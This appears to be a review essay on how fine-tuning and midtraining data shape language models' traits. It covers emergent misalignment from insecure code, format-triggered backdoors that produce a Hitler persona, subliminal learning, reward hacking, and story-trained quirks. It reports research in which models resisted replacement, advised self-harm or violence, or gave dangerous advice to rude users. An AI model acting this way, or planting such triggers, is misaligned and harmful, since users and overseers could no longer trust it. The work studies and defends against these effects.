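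The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences, one based on affordability and the other on America. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each set. The published *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset includes a survey of Llama's views on regional American food and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack that presents Llama as the reviewer. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

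After this training, the copy given documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible things in held-out domains such as art, transport and fashion. The copy given documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The values spread less well when the researchers replaced the conversations about cheese with general training in following instructions.

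One way to understand the result is to imagine a model choosing between two explanations of the cheese examples, D. By Bayes' rule,

P(affordability | D) / P(America | D) = [P(D | affordability) / P(D | America)] × [P(affordability) / P(America)].

Both values predict the same choices of cheese, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and the examples barely change the odds. The documents affect the second ratio, the odds before the model has seen any examples. A language model does not literally do this calculation, but the calculation shows how descriptions can help determine which trait the model infers from examples that fit more than one.

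The documents in this experiment explicitly and repeatedly connected the preferences to the value. A scientist's papers may all show a preference for large samples without explaining why. An essay by the scientist explaining the preference could then affect what a model learns from all the papers.

### Bare rules and explained rules

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, using tests like Anthropic's in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. They wrote a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgment and why the agent should doubt its own arguments that the end justifies the means. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools or emails, so they were very different from the tests.

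| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before documents and demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and demonstrations together worked far better than training on either alone. Adding the documents also cut the number of demonstrations needed for a similar result by a factor of about 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of demonstration. But enough demonstrations of the right kind can make the documents unnecessary, at least on this test: Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment without them when it trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written-out reasoning.

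To find out what a spec should contain, the researchers compared three versions with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to better behavior than the rules alone.

Explanations were especially good at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Learning a rule's purpose may make it harder for a model to reinterpret the wording in this way. Both subrules and explanations improved behavior overall, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are always better.

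### When the examples disagree with the documents

Documents have much less influence once the demonstrations favor a different trait. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) showed this with an invented job in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

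In tests where the motives conflicted, the models mostly acted on the one they had read about. Those trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those trained on profit chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored the opposite motive. The rate of following the charter fell to 13%, and the rate of choosing the profitable ship fell to 46%, even though the models had read 190 million tokens of midtraining text.

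The calculation for the cheese experiment makes this less surprising. An example that fits both motives equally well gives no evidence about which is right, so only the 164 conflicting examples provided any. If each of those were 10% more likely under one motive than the other, together they would multiply the odds in its favor by about six million. Real demonstrations of a person's outlook will usually include some that conflict with how the person describes it, and a model may learn more from those than from the description.

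The change did not show in conversation with the models. Those trained on the charter still knew its rules and endorsed them about as often as before, but they now usually chose profit.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that were covered in the documents but not demonstrated in the later examples. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the researchers tested the other two. Training on documents about the charter raised the rate of following these two rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller one. The documents contained examples of dispatchers following the two rules, and the benefit was smaller when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions. Some of the success of training on documents may therefore come from demonstrations inside them.

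Training on documents can also fail to undo an association that a model learned in pretraining. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad AI. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training prevented the wider misbehavior.

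The same method worked when the connection was new. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which reward hackers favor consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results. A model trained on these documents and then trained to hack gave consequentialist reasons more often on a wide range of ethical questions. The researchers tested only one model, and their documents contained far less text than pretraining, so a larger collection might also break old connections. If new connections do prove easier to teach than old ones are to break, documents would have the most trouble teaching an outlook that combines opinions rarely found together in pretraining text, because the model would already have learned to associate holding one with rejecting the other.

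## Traits inferred from narrow examples

A model can also pick up a trait from examples, without any document describing it. Researchers first showed something similar with facts, finding that a model could work out a fact that no single training example stated.

### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five large cities meaningless names, such as City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from other cities. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Istanbul as 2,300 km, and another gave the distance to Seoul as 9,000 km. Enough of these examples identify City 50337 as Paris, though none names Paris. The researchers compared each city only with others at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess from a close neighbor. They also added noise to the distances so that the figures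 would not match any in the model's pretraining data.

After about 5,000 examples for each city, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. In multiple-choice questions about local food, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the wrong answers came from neighboring countries and the training examples never mentioned food. To answer these questions correctly, the model had to combine what it had inferred about City 50337 with facts about Paris from its earlier training.

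In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model on inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a random six-letter name. The model then defined the functions correctly in code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers mismatched the names and definitions. It also worked back from an output to a possible input 60% of the time, compared with 11%. The reversal curse might have prevented this, since the examples always went from input to output. The researchers suggest that the model succeeded because it had learned during pretraining how to invert simple functions.

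A third task trained models on single flips of biased coins. Distinguishing a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so the models had to combine many examples. Their accuracy was low, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell from a model's answers which of the two coins it had trained on.

The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for an answer without written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden facts during training, because the models would have struggled to work those facts out from remembered examples when answering.

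The models also did poorly when the hidden fact had no name. In the task that tested this, each example came from one of two functions chosen at random, and nothing in the text identified either. The models picked the right pair from a list more often than chance, but still rarely. A model can attach its inferences to a name like City 50337, but a habit of judgment that runs through someone's papers usually has no label.

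A commenter on a forum post by Treutlein and colleagues suggested that a model can already represent an idea such as "subtract 176", and that each training step strengthens the connection between the function's new name and that idea. In this account, once the connection is strong enough, the model can define and discuss the function using abilities it gained in pretraining. Someone pointed out in reply that the models learned to predict the training examples much more reliably than they learned to state the rule. In a follow-up check, a model's ability to apply a function to unfamiliar inputs correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with its ability to define that function.

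### From insecure code to broad misbehavior

Language models fine-tuned on narrow examples can develop broader traits. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. Its responses to prompts unrelated to programming then included advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and calls to eradicate humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in many models with other training data, such as bad medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where the rate of deception rose by 23 percentage points, but cites an earlier test in which insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B.

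The source of the examples also matters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), machine-written bad advice on many subjects made models broadly misaligned. Human-written data did so only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. If other traits behave the same way, a model might learn less from a person's real writing than from examples a machine wrote to convey one trait, and later training might erase what it learned.

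Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies measure emergent misalignment with a small set of questions and an AI judge, and that such tests can misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment. They built a larger test covering eight kinds of bad behavior. Training on good answers instead of bad ones, with the same prompts, produced almost no emergent misalignment, so the content of the bad answers was probably responsible. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so "misaligned" covers several traits, and the training data affects which ones a model acquires.

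### Old bird names and harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples of 19th-century bird names, and the model then behaved as though it lived in that century. It gave the wrong number of American states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, they trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

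The model could have fitted the training examples equally well by using old names for birds and behaving normally the rest of the time. Betley and colleagues suggest that it learned a broader change instead because pretraining made that easier. The pretraining data contains many texts with 19th-century speakers, but presumably none with a speaker who is from the 19th century only when discussing birds. As in the cheese experiment, what the model had learned earlier determined how it generalized from the examples.

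They also cite work on bad medical advice, in which confining the bad behavior to medicine took a larger change to a model's weights than letting it spread. They offer all this as an explanation after the fact and have no general theory of how a new dataset will affect a model. They also think the model may have learned a loose set of characters and behaviors that share only a time period, rather than one consistent character.

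Another dataset from the same paper contained 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favorite music (Wagner), written as questions and answers. Each fact is harmless and true of many other people. A model trained on all of them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

Betley and colleagues then gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the data. The new model behaved like Hitler only when the prompt used that format. A model trained on a scientist's papers might similarly show the scientist's judgment when writing something that looks like a paper, but not when answering a casual question.

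### Famous people and unfamiliar ones

The Hitler result depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The 90 facts contained little about his politics, but they were enough to identify him, and the model had already learned about his politics because thousands of books have been written about him. Betley and colleagues found something similar with American presidents. They trained a model to act like a particular president whenever the prompt contained a code that included that president's number. For example, the code 57201609 contains 16, which stands for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. In some training runs but not others, the model also acted like presidents whose codes it had never seen. The successful models learned what the number meant from the codes, but they had already learned what the presidents were like in pretraining.

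A model can't identify someone it has never read about. Suppose the distances in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues had been measured from an obscure village instead of Paris. The model could have learned where the village was and guessed at its food from the surrounding region, but it would have missed a dish eaten only there. A model might similarly infer from an unfamiliar researcher's papers that the researcher is a familiar type, such as the cautious statistician, and then fill in the opinions such people usually hold. Those guesses would tend to be right only where the researcher is typical of the type.

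*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives an extreme example of this dependence on earlier knowledge. It tested a model on the Gene Ontology, a catalog that assigns an identifying code to each term for what genes do. After fine-tuning on some pairs of terms and codes, the model gave the right code for only 5.8% of 379 other terms that it had previously got wrong. It almost never succeeded with the 338 terms whose codes it had failed to produce before fine-tuning even when the researchers sampled its answers with a lot of randomness. However, one term's code reveals little about another's, while a person's opinions are usually more connected.

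Some evidence suggests that a model can learn an unfamiliar thing if it consists of familiar parts. Treutlein and colleagues' models did well with functions such as x + 883, which are probably rare in pretraining text, but did poorly with functions that both multiply and add. The outlook of an unfamiliar researcher could also be a new combination of traits that the model knows separately. If the comparison holds, an outlook with many interacting parts would be harder to learn than one with a single unusual feature.

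### Politics from economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether a model would pick up a general outlook from examples on a narrow subject when there was no famous person for it to identify. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The right-leaning answer on taxes emphasizes that taxing capital discourages investment, and the left-leaning one that wealth is concentrated at the top. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the instructions told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

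The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about other subjects. An AI judge scored each response from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows the average change in score from the original model across ten subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and medicine. It also includes results for some of their other training sets and for a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B.

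| Training text and model | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Academic answers on economics, GPT-4.1 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Practical answers on business and finance, GPT-4.1 | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| Think tanks' published answers, GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Academic answers on economics, Gemma 3 12B | −0.04 | +0.09 |

The shift was largest on ideological subjects but also appeared on everyday matters such as planning a vacation. Responses to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern after training on liberal and conservative conversations, with smaller shifts on questions less similar in meaning to the training topics.

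Some of the transfer was superficial. When the researchers asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often than the original model did. Their choices between east and west did not change. Graham and colleagues think the models may simply have associated the two meanings of "right".

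The fine-tuned models also gave some extreme answers, which are harder to interpret. On prompts designed to draw out far-right views, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 for the model trained on right-leaning economics. But the model trained on balanced answers also scored 0.28, and the right-leaning model became more extreme on prompts about far-left views too. Training on confident academic prose may have made all these models more likely to argue for whatever a prompt suggested. The average shifts in the table are better evidence that a political outlook spread, because the two versions moved in opposite directions.

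The models seemed to learn particular kinds of people rather than positions on a left-right scale. The one trained on right-leaning economics would engage with claims about race and intelligence if they were in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories. Another model, trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, gave right-wing answers about transgender people and left-wing ones about the environment. This tendency may help with learning an individual's outlook, since few people fit neatly on one political scale. But it could also mean the model had learned a stereotype.

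Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The prompt reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions, but little of the right-leaning model's shift on most other subjects. A model can therefore give answers that fit an author's position in the author's field without extending that position to other subjects.

The effect also weakened when the researchers mixed each set of economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant responses. The left-leaning model still shifted significantly in all ten subjects, though only about half as much as before, while the right-leaning model shifted significantly in only two.

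The think-tank results in the table are the most relevant to learning from real authors, because people wrote the training text. It consists of questions and answers from the websites of organizations such as the Cato Institute on the right and the Economic Policy Institute on the left. The right-leaning text was mostly about taxes and economic policy, yet the model's score on the environment fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Graham and colleagues consider this a weaker test of how far an outlook spreads, because the texts are openly political and the left-leaning set covers some of the tested subjects. They also ran each version only once. Still, the results show that human-written text can shift a model's views on other subjects, though these texts express the positions of organizations, which are easier to recognize than one person's.

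### Politics from sports teams

Fine-tuning a model on a preference can also change its politics without giving it the outlook that people associate with that preference. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favorite team, using 99 teams from the American South for one copy and 98 from coastal states for the other. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal.

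Both copies changed in similar ways. They rated gun rights, usually a conservative cause, and abortion rights, usually a liberal one, more highly than the original model did. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always gave 9. When Terry asked them to explain such answers, their explanations sometimes supported the rating and sometimes contradicted it or made no sense. After a rating of 1, for example, one copy wrote that marriage equality is a basic human right.

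Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having. They may also have become less coherent, which would spread their ratings across the scale without giving them new political views. Either would explain why both copies changed in much the same way.

Matters of taste can affect a model's politics. In one experiment by Graham and colleagues, answers expressing a preference for country music moved GPT-4.1 to the right, and answers expressing a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop moved it to the left. Those answers included reasons and attitudes, such as a complaint about "filthy" lyrics, while Terry's examples contained only the names of teams. The two experiments also used different models, and Terry's two sets of teams may not have been very distinct, since some states, such as Florida, are both Southern and coastal.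 Still, the comparison suggests that a bare list of someone's choices may convey less of their outlook than a few sentences explaining those choices.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

These studies usually measure how far a trait has spread only after training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule to predict the spread. They fine-tuned five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters to either give unsafe advice or be sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable) in one domain, then measured how often each model showed the trait in others. They also varied the training settings and the amount of data, so that some models learned the trait much better than others.

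A plot of the two rates gives a curve, but it becomes nearly a straight line after a probit transformation. This replaces each rate p with z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In other words, z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of about 84% becomes 1, and a rate of about 16% becomes −1. The rule is then

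z_out = a + b z_in,

where z_in comes from the rate in the training domain and z_out from the rate in another domain. The intercept a sets how common the trait is elsewhere when its rate in the training domain is 50%. The slope b sets how quickly it becomes more common elsewhere as the model learns it better.

For illustration, take a = −0.5 and b = 0.6:

| Rate in the training domain | z_in | z_out | Predicted rate elsewhere |
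|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 81% |

When the trait's rate in the training domain rises from 90% to 99%, the predicted rate elsewhere rises by about 20 percentage points. Someone who stopped training when the trait seemed almost fully learned might therefore stop while its rate in other domains was still rising.

For each pair of domains, such as medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the results from all five models. The line explained at least 90% of the variation in z_out in each of the 14 pairs in their main results. Changes to common settings, such as the learning rate or the length of training, mostly moved a model along the same line. These changes could make a trait spread less, but mainly by making the model learn it less well.

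The rule has several exceptions. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 for medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Predictions for a model left out of the fit explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice, compared with 94% for sycophancy.

How well a trait spreads can also depend on which layers are updated during training. Updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medical to do-it-yourself advice, while updating only the last three gave 0.37. Sycophancy, however, appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain in both cases.

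The rule would be difficult to apply to a researcher's outlook. Fitting the line would first require measuring the same trait in both domains across several trained models. That might work for a habit a judge can count, such as asking whether anyone has replicated a result. It would be much harder for how a researcher balances caution against urgency, because a good answer depends on the case and there may be no single behavior to count.

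### Traits passed on through numbers

In the experiments above, the training examples have some connection to the trait, even if it is only the name of a bird. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also pass a trait to another model through data with no apparent connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an experimenter tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. The experimenter discards any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may then name the cat.

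Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a direction similar to the teacher's, which can give it the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the training text destroys the signal, which suggests that the meaning of the text does not transmit the trait.

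The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In one experiment with wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 9% to 50% with the best adapter size, but only to 13% with the same adapter when they removed the standard opening instructions that had been in the prompt during training. They found no effect when they trained all of a model's weights, although others later found one in a smaller model.

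It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind use teachers that like the chosen animal. A student that keeps mentioning owls may have learned to like them, or the idea of an owl may simply come up more easily.

Students that start from a different base model from their teacher's usually learn nothing this way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the skill of counting letters. Training on a better teacher's answers to ordinary requests raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a comparison model whose teacher had no special training.

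Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model, at least for small models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the Pythia students came to favor the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase in its probability among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of pretraining data, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

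A human author and a language model share no base model, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a researcher's outlook to pass through unrelated text. A model can learn from the researcher only through the content and style of the papers. But if a developer had another model rewrite the papers or expand them into more training text, and that model shared a base with the one being trained, it could pass on its own preferences along with the researcher's.

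## Traits absorbed from characters in stories

In the experiments on bird names, economics and sports teams, the training examples were the Assistant's own answers. *Story Imprinting* tested whether the Assistant would also pick up traits from human characters in stories, including attitudes the characters never state.

### How the researchers wrote the stories

Each story is about 500 to 1,000 words long and shows two people talking, usually one who wants help and one who gives it. A language model first wrote only the dialogue. In response to a second prompt, a model then added narration while keeping what the characters say. The same conversation could therefore have different descriptions of how a character looks and moves. If models trained on the different versions behave differently, the narration is the likely cause.

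The researchers turned each story into a training conversation in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the trait, and the Assistant writes it. They then tested the models in ordinary chats unrelated to stories.

### Spreadsheets and body language

In the experiment on preferences, GPT-5.4-mini wrote conversations in which a helper gives good advice, either about spreadsheets or about a painful event such as losing a job. The helper never expresses an opinion of the task. Kimi-K2 then added three versions of narration. In one, the helper's body language suggests that they like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. In another, it suggests the opposite, and in the neutral version, it suggests no attitude.

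Kimi-K2 sometimes named the attitude despite instructions not to, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen the stories. A story could mention a grip tightening on a pen but was disqualified if it described "a posture of someone leaning into unwanted labor". The remaining hints are implicit but not subtle. When someone asks one helper about ranges (groups of spreadsheet cells), the helper's fingers pause "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous".

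The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind and then asked it which of two tasks it would prefer. They also tested a held-out pair of categories, logic tasks (such as solving a hard Sudoku) and comfort media (such as finding a romance novel to suit someone's mood). The table shows the average probability of each choice.

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic over comfort media |
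|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The neutral stories are the best comparison because they show the effect of training on stories in general. Compared with them, the "likes" stories raised the model's preference for spreadsheets by 23 percentage points and its preference for logic by 25. The "dislikes" stories lowered its preference for spreadsheets by 27 points but its preference for logic by only 4. So the evidence that the model learned a broader taste for analytical work comes mostly from the "likes" stories.

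The researchers got similar results with stories about Latin and botany. After training on stories whose helpers like Latin, Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin over botany 81% of the time, compared with 22% after stories whose helpers dislike it. The gap was about as large when the choice was between Ancient Greek and zoology (84% and 28%), but much smaller between cryptography and the study of fungi (70% and 50%). The preference spread to other subjects, but less strongly to those further from the ones in the stories.

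GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 67% of the time after the "likes" stories and 19% after the "dislikes" stories. A Kimi model wrote the narration, so this result in an unrelated model suggests that the preference did not depend on the hidden signals involved in subliminal learning. But the 19% is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 learned a dislike, because it chose spreadsheets only 24% of the time before any training, and the neutral stories also made it choose them much less often. These tests also measure only which task a model picks when asked, and a model that avoids spreadsheets when given a choice may still do the same work on them.

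### Bad advice after an insult

Another experiment used a trait that depends on how other people behave. In some stories, a helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then stays friendly while giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. Of these, 100 (1.7%) showed this behavior, and the rest showed polite conversations. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the polite stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. The stories covered only low-stakes everyday subjects, while the tests covered matters such as insulin doses and pension contributions.

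Some of the 16% may come from the model giving in to a user who seemed to reject its advice. To check this, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a user who has mentioned an eight-month-old son insults the model and then asks whether to add banana or honey to the boy's oatmeal. Honey can cause botulism in infants. In tests like this, the model trained on 100 harmful stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, while a model trained on 2,000 did so in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. The clearest evidence that a model learned to respond to insults with harmful advice therefore comes from training in which a third of the stories showed this behavior.

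### Which characters have the most influence

To find out which kinds of story characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers trained models on 8,000 stories in which two kinds of main character had different quirks. The main character is helpful and polite in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. When the other person forbids something, the helpful character starts mentioning bees and the dismissive one starts mentioning crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one quirk was easier to learn than the other.

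When a user forbade something in a later chat, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. The researchers call the Assistant's tendency to adopt more from characters who resemble it the affinity effect. The gap was smaller when the rival character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, with rates of about 30% for the helpful character's quirk and 20% for the rival's.

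The model had learned both quirks but mostly showed one. The researchers brought out the other with a system prompt, an instruction placed before a conversation. Telling the model to be dismissive made the dismissive character's quirk the more common one, and telling it to be sarcastic did the same for the sarcastic character's quirk. In another set of stories, the rival was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply in French. The more of these features the researchers added to the system prompt, the more the model showed the rival's quirk and the less it showed the helpful character's.

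The effect does not depend on the Assistant having "written" the stories during training. The researchers also trained a base model, which had no training as an assistant, directly on the story text, and prompted it with sample dialogues to play either a helpful AI or a grumpy friend called Fred. The helpful AI mostly picked up the quirks of helpful characters, and Fred picked up more from dismissive and sarcastic ones.

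Mixing the stories with text like that used in pretraining made the effect much weaker in the base model, so a few stories in a large collection might have little influence. But some evidence suggests that ordinary training text can matter. *Story Imprinting* cites an earlier study that looked for the pretraining documents that most influenced an AI's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

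### Elite universities

The affinity effect can also reveal less obvious resemblances between the Assistant and groups of people. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the name of the helper's university, for example on a sweatshirt or a mug, and filled it with either elite universities, such as Yale, or less prestigious ones, such as Wichita State. When the other character says they are confused, helpers from one group start mentioning otters and helpers from the other octopuses.

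GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' in 21.7%. The elite helpers had more influence in all six combinations of animals and narrative style tested, but their lead ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi-K2.6 showed no clear difference when trained with larger weight updates.

The researchers suggest that the Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities incidentally, for instance because it has technical expertise in many subjects. Developers do not train it to think of itself as a graduate of any university. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* describes a related pattern in the life stories Claude sometimes invents. Claude has presented itself as a philosophy professor living in San Francisco, though Anthropic never told it to. The post quotes someone who has never seen Claude claim to be a long-haul truck driver or a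 teenage mother.

### Moral priorities

The researchers then tested whether university names could also affect a model's moral views. In each story, one character argues for either protecting future generations or helping people alive today, and the other asks questions. In one dataset, the characters who favor future generations come from elite universities and those who favor people alive today do not. Another dataset reverses this, and a third assigns the universities at random. All three contain the same 6,000 stories apart from the universities.

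After training, GPT-4.1 answered open questions about moral priorities and chose between pairs of invented charities. The table shows how often the model favored the future.

| Training stories | Open questions | Charity choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favor the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favor the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

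In both tests, the model moved toward the position of the elite characters. In the charity test, comparing the result only with the untrained model would be misleading. Training with universities assigned at random raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%, although the stories argued for each side equally often. The 44.8% in the last row is higher than the untrained model's 16.3% but lower than this 69.2% baseline, so the elite characters moved the model toward the present. Kimi-K2.6 also shifted far toward the future on both tests when universities were assigned at random.

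The researchers do not establish what caused the baseline shift. Thousands of arguments about future generations may have made the models more willing to choose charities they rarely chose before, even though half of the arguments were against choosing them.

The university effect could be deference to prestige. Slocum and colleagues found almost no such deference, but their documents all agreed with one another, unlike the elite and non-elite characters. Deference is a less natural explanation for the otters, because mentioning otters is a habit, not a claim someone could believe.

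### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a general theory of why training changes the Assistant's character. In this theory, pretraining leaves a model with many hypotheses about which of its personas the Assistant is, and later training provides evidence about which hypothesis is right. If the training data pairs a prompt x with a response y, the hypotheses that predict y become more likely and the others less likely. On this account, one predicts the effect of training by asking what sort of character would respond to x with y.

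This explains why training a model on insecure code can lead to broad misbehavior. A programmer who adds security flaws that nobody requested is more likely than most to be malicious. If the user asks for insecure code, the same flaws show only that the programmer follows instructions. The theory therefore predicts that models trained on that version of the data will not become broadly misaligned, and they do not.

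*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity while they played many different characters. Marks and colleagues cite its finding that the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals, along a direction that already exists in the models before they are trained as assistants. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotional content from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of chat models. Both results suggest that later training reuses what a model learned in pretraining, but they do not show that choosing a persona explains everything the Assistant does.

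*Story Imprinting* may conflict with the theory. Its stories are about people and told in the third person, so they give no direct evidence about the Assistant. The quirks are also arbitrary. No familiar sort of person talks about crows after hearing "don't", so pretraining probably did not supply a suitable persona to select.

The researchers propose a different explanation, based on the model's internal state at the moment that sets off a behavior. In a story, this might be the state just after someone insults the helper. Training teaches the model to follow that state with bad advice. If a user then insults the Assistant, the model's state may be similar enough to produce bad advice as well. In their notation,

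L_T(story) → B generalizes to L_T(test) → B,

where L_T is the model's state just after the trigger T, and B is the behavior. The more similar the two states are, the more likely the behavior is to carry over. A character's earlier conduct is part of what the state represents, which would explain why helpful characters influence a helpful Assistant more than dismissive ones do.

### How a defender could reply

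A defender of the persona selection model could say that the stories change how each kind of persona behaves, while the Assistant remains the same kind of persona. In symbols, the probability of a behavior b in a context x is

P(b | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) P(b | x, k),

where k stands for each persona that the model might be playing. Training on old bird names changes P(k | x), because it makes a 19th-century speaker more likely. The stories could instead change P(b | x, k), by teaching the model that helpful people mention bees when someone forbids something. The Assistant is still a helpful persona, so it mentions bees too. A system prompt asking for a dismissive persona changes P(k | x), and the crows appear.

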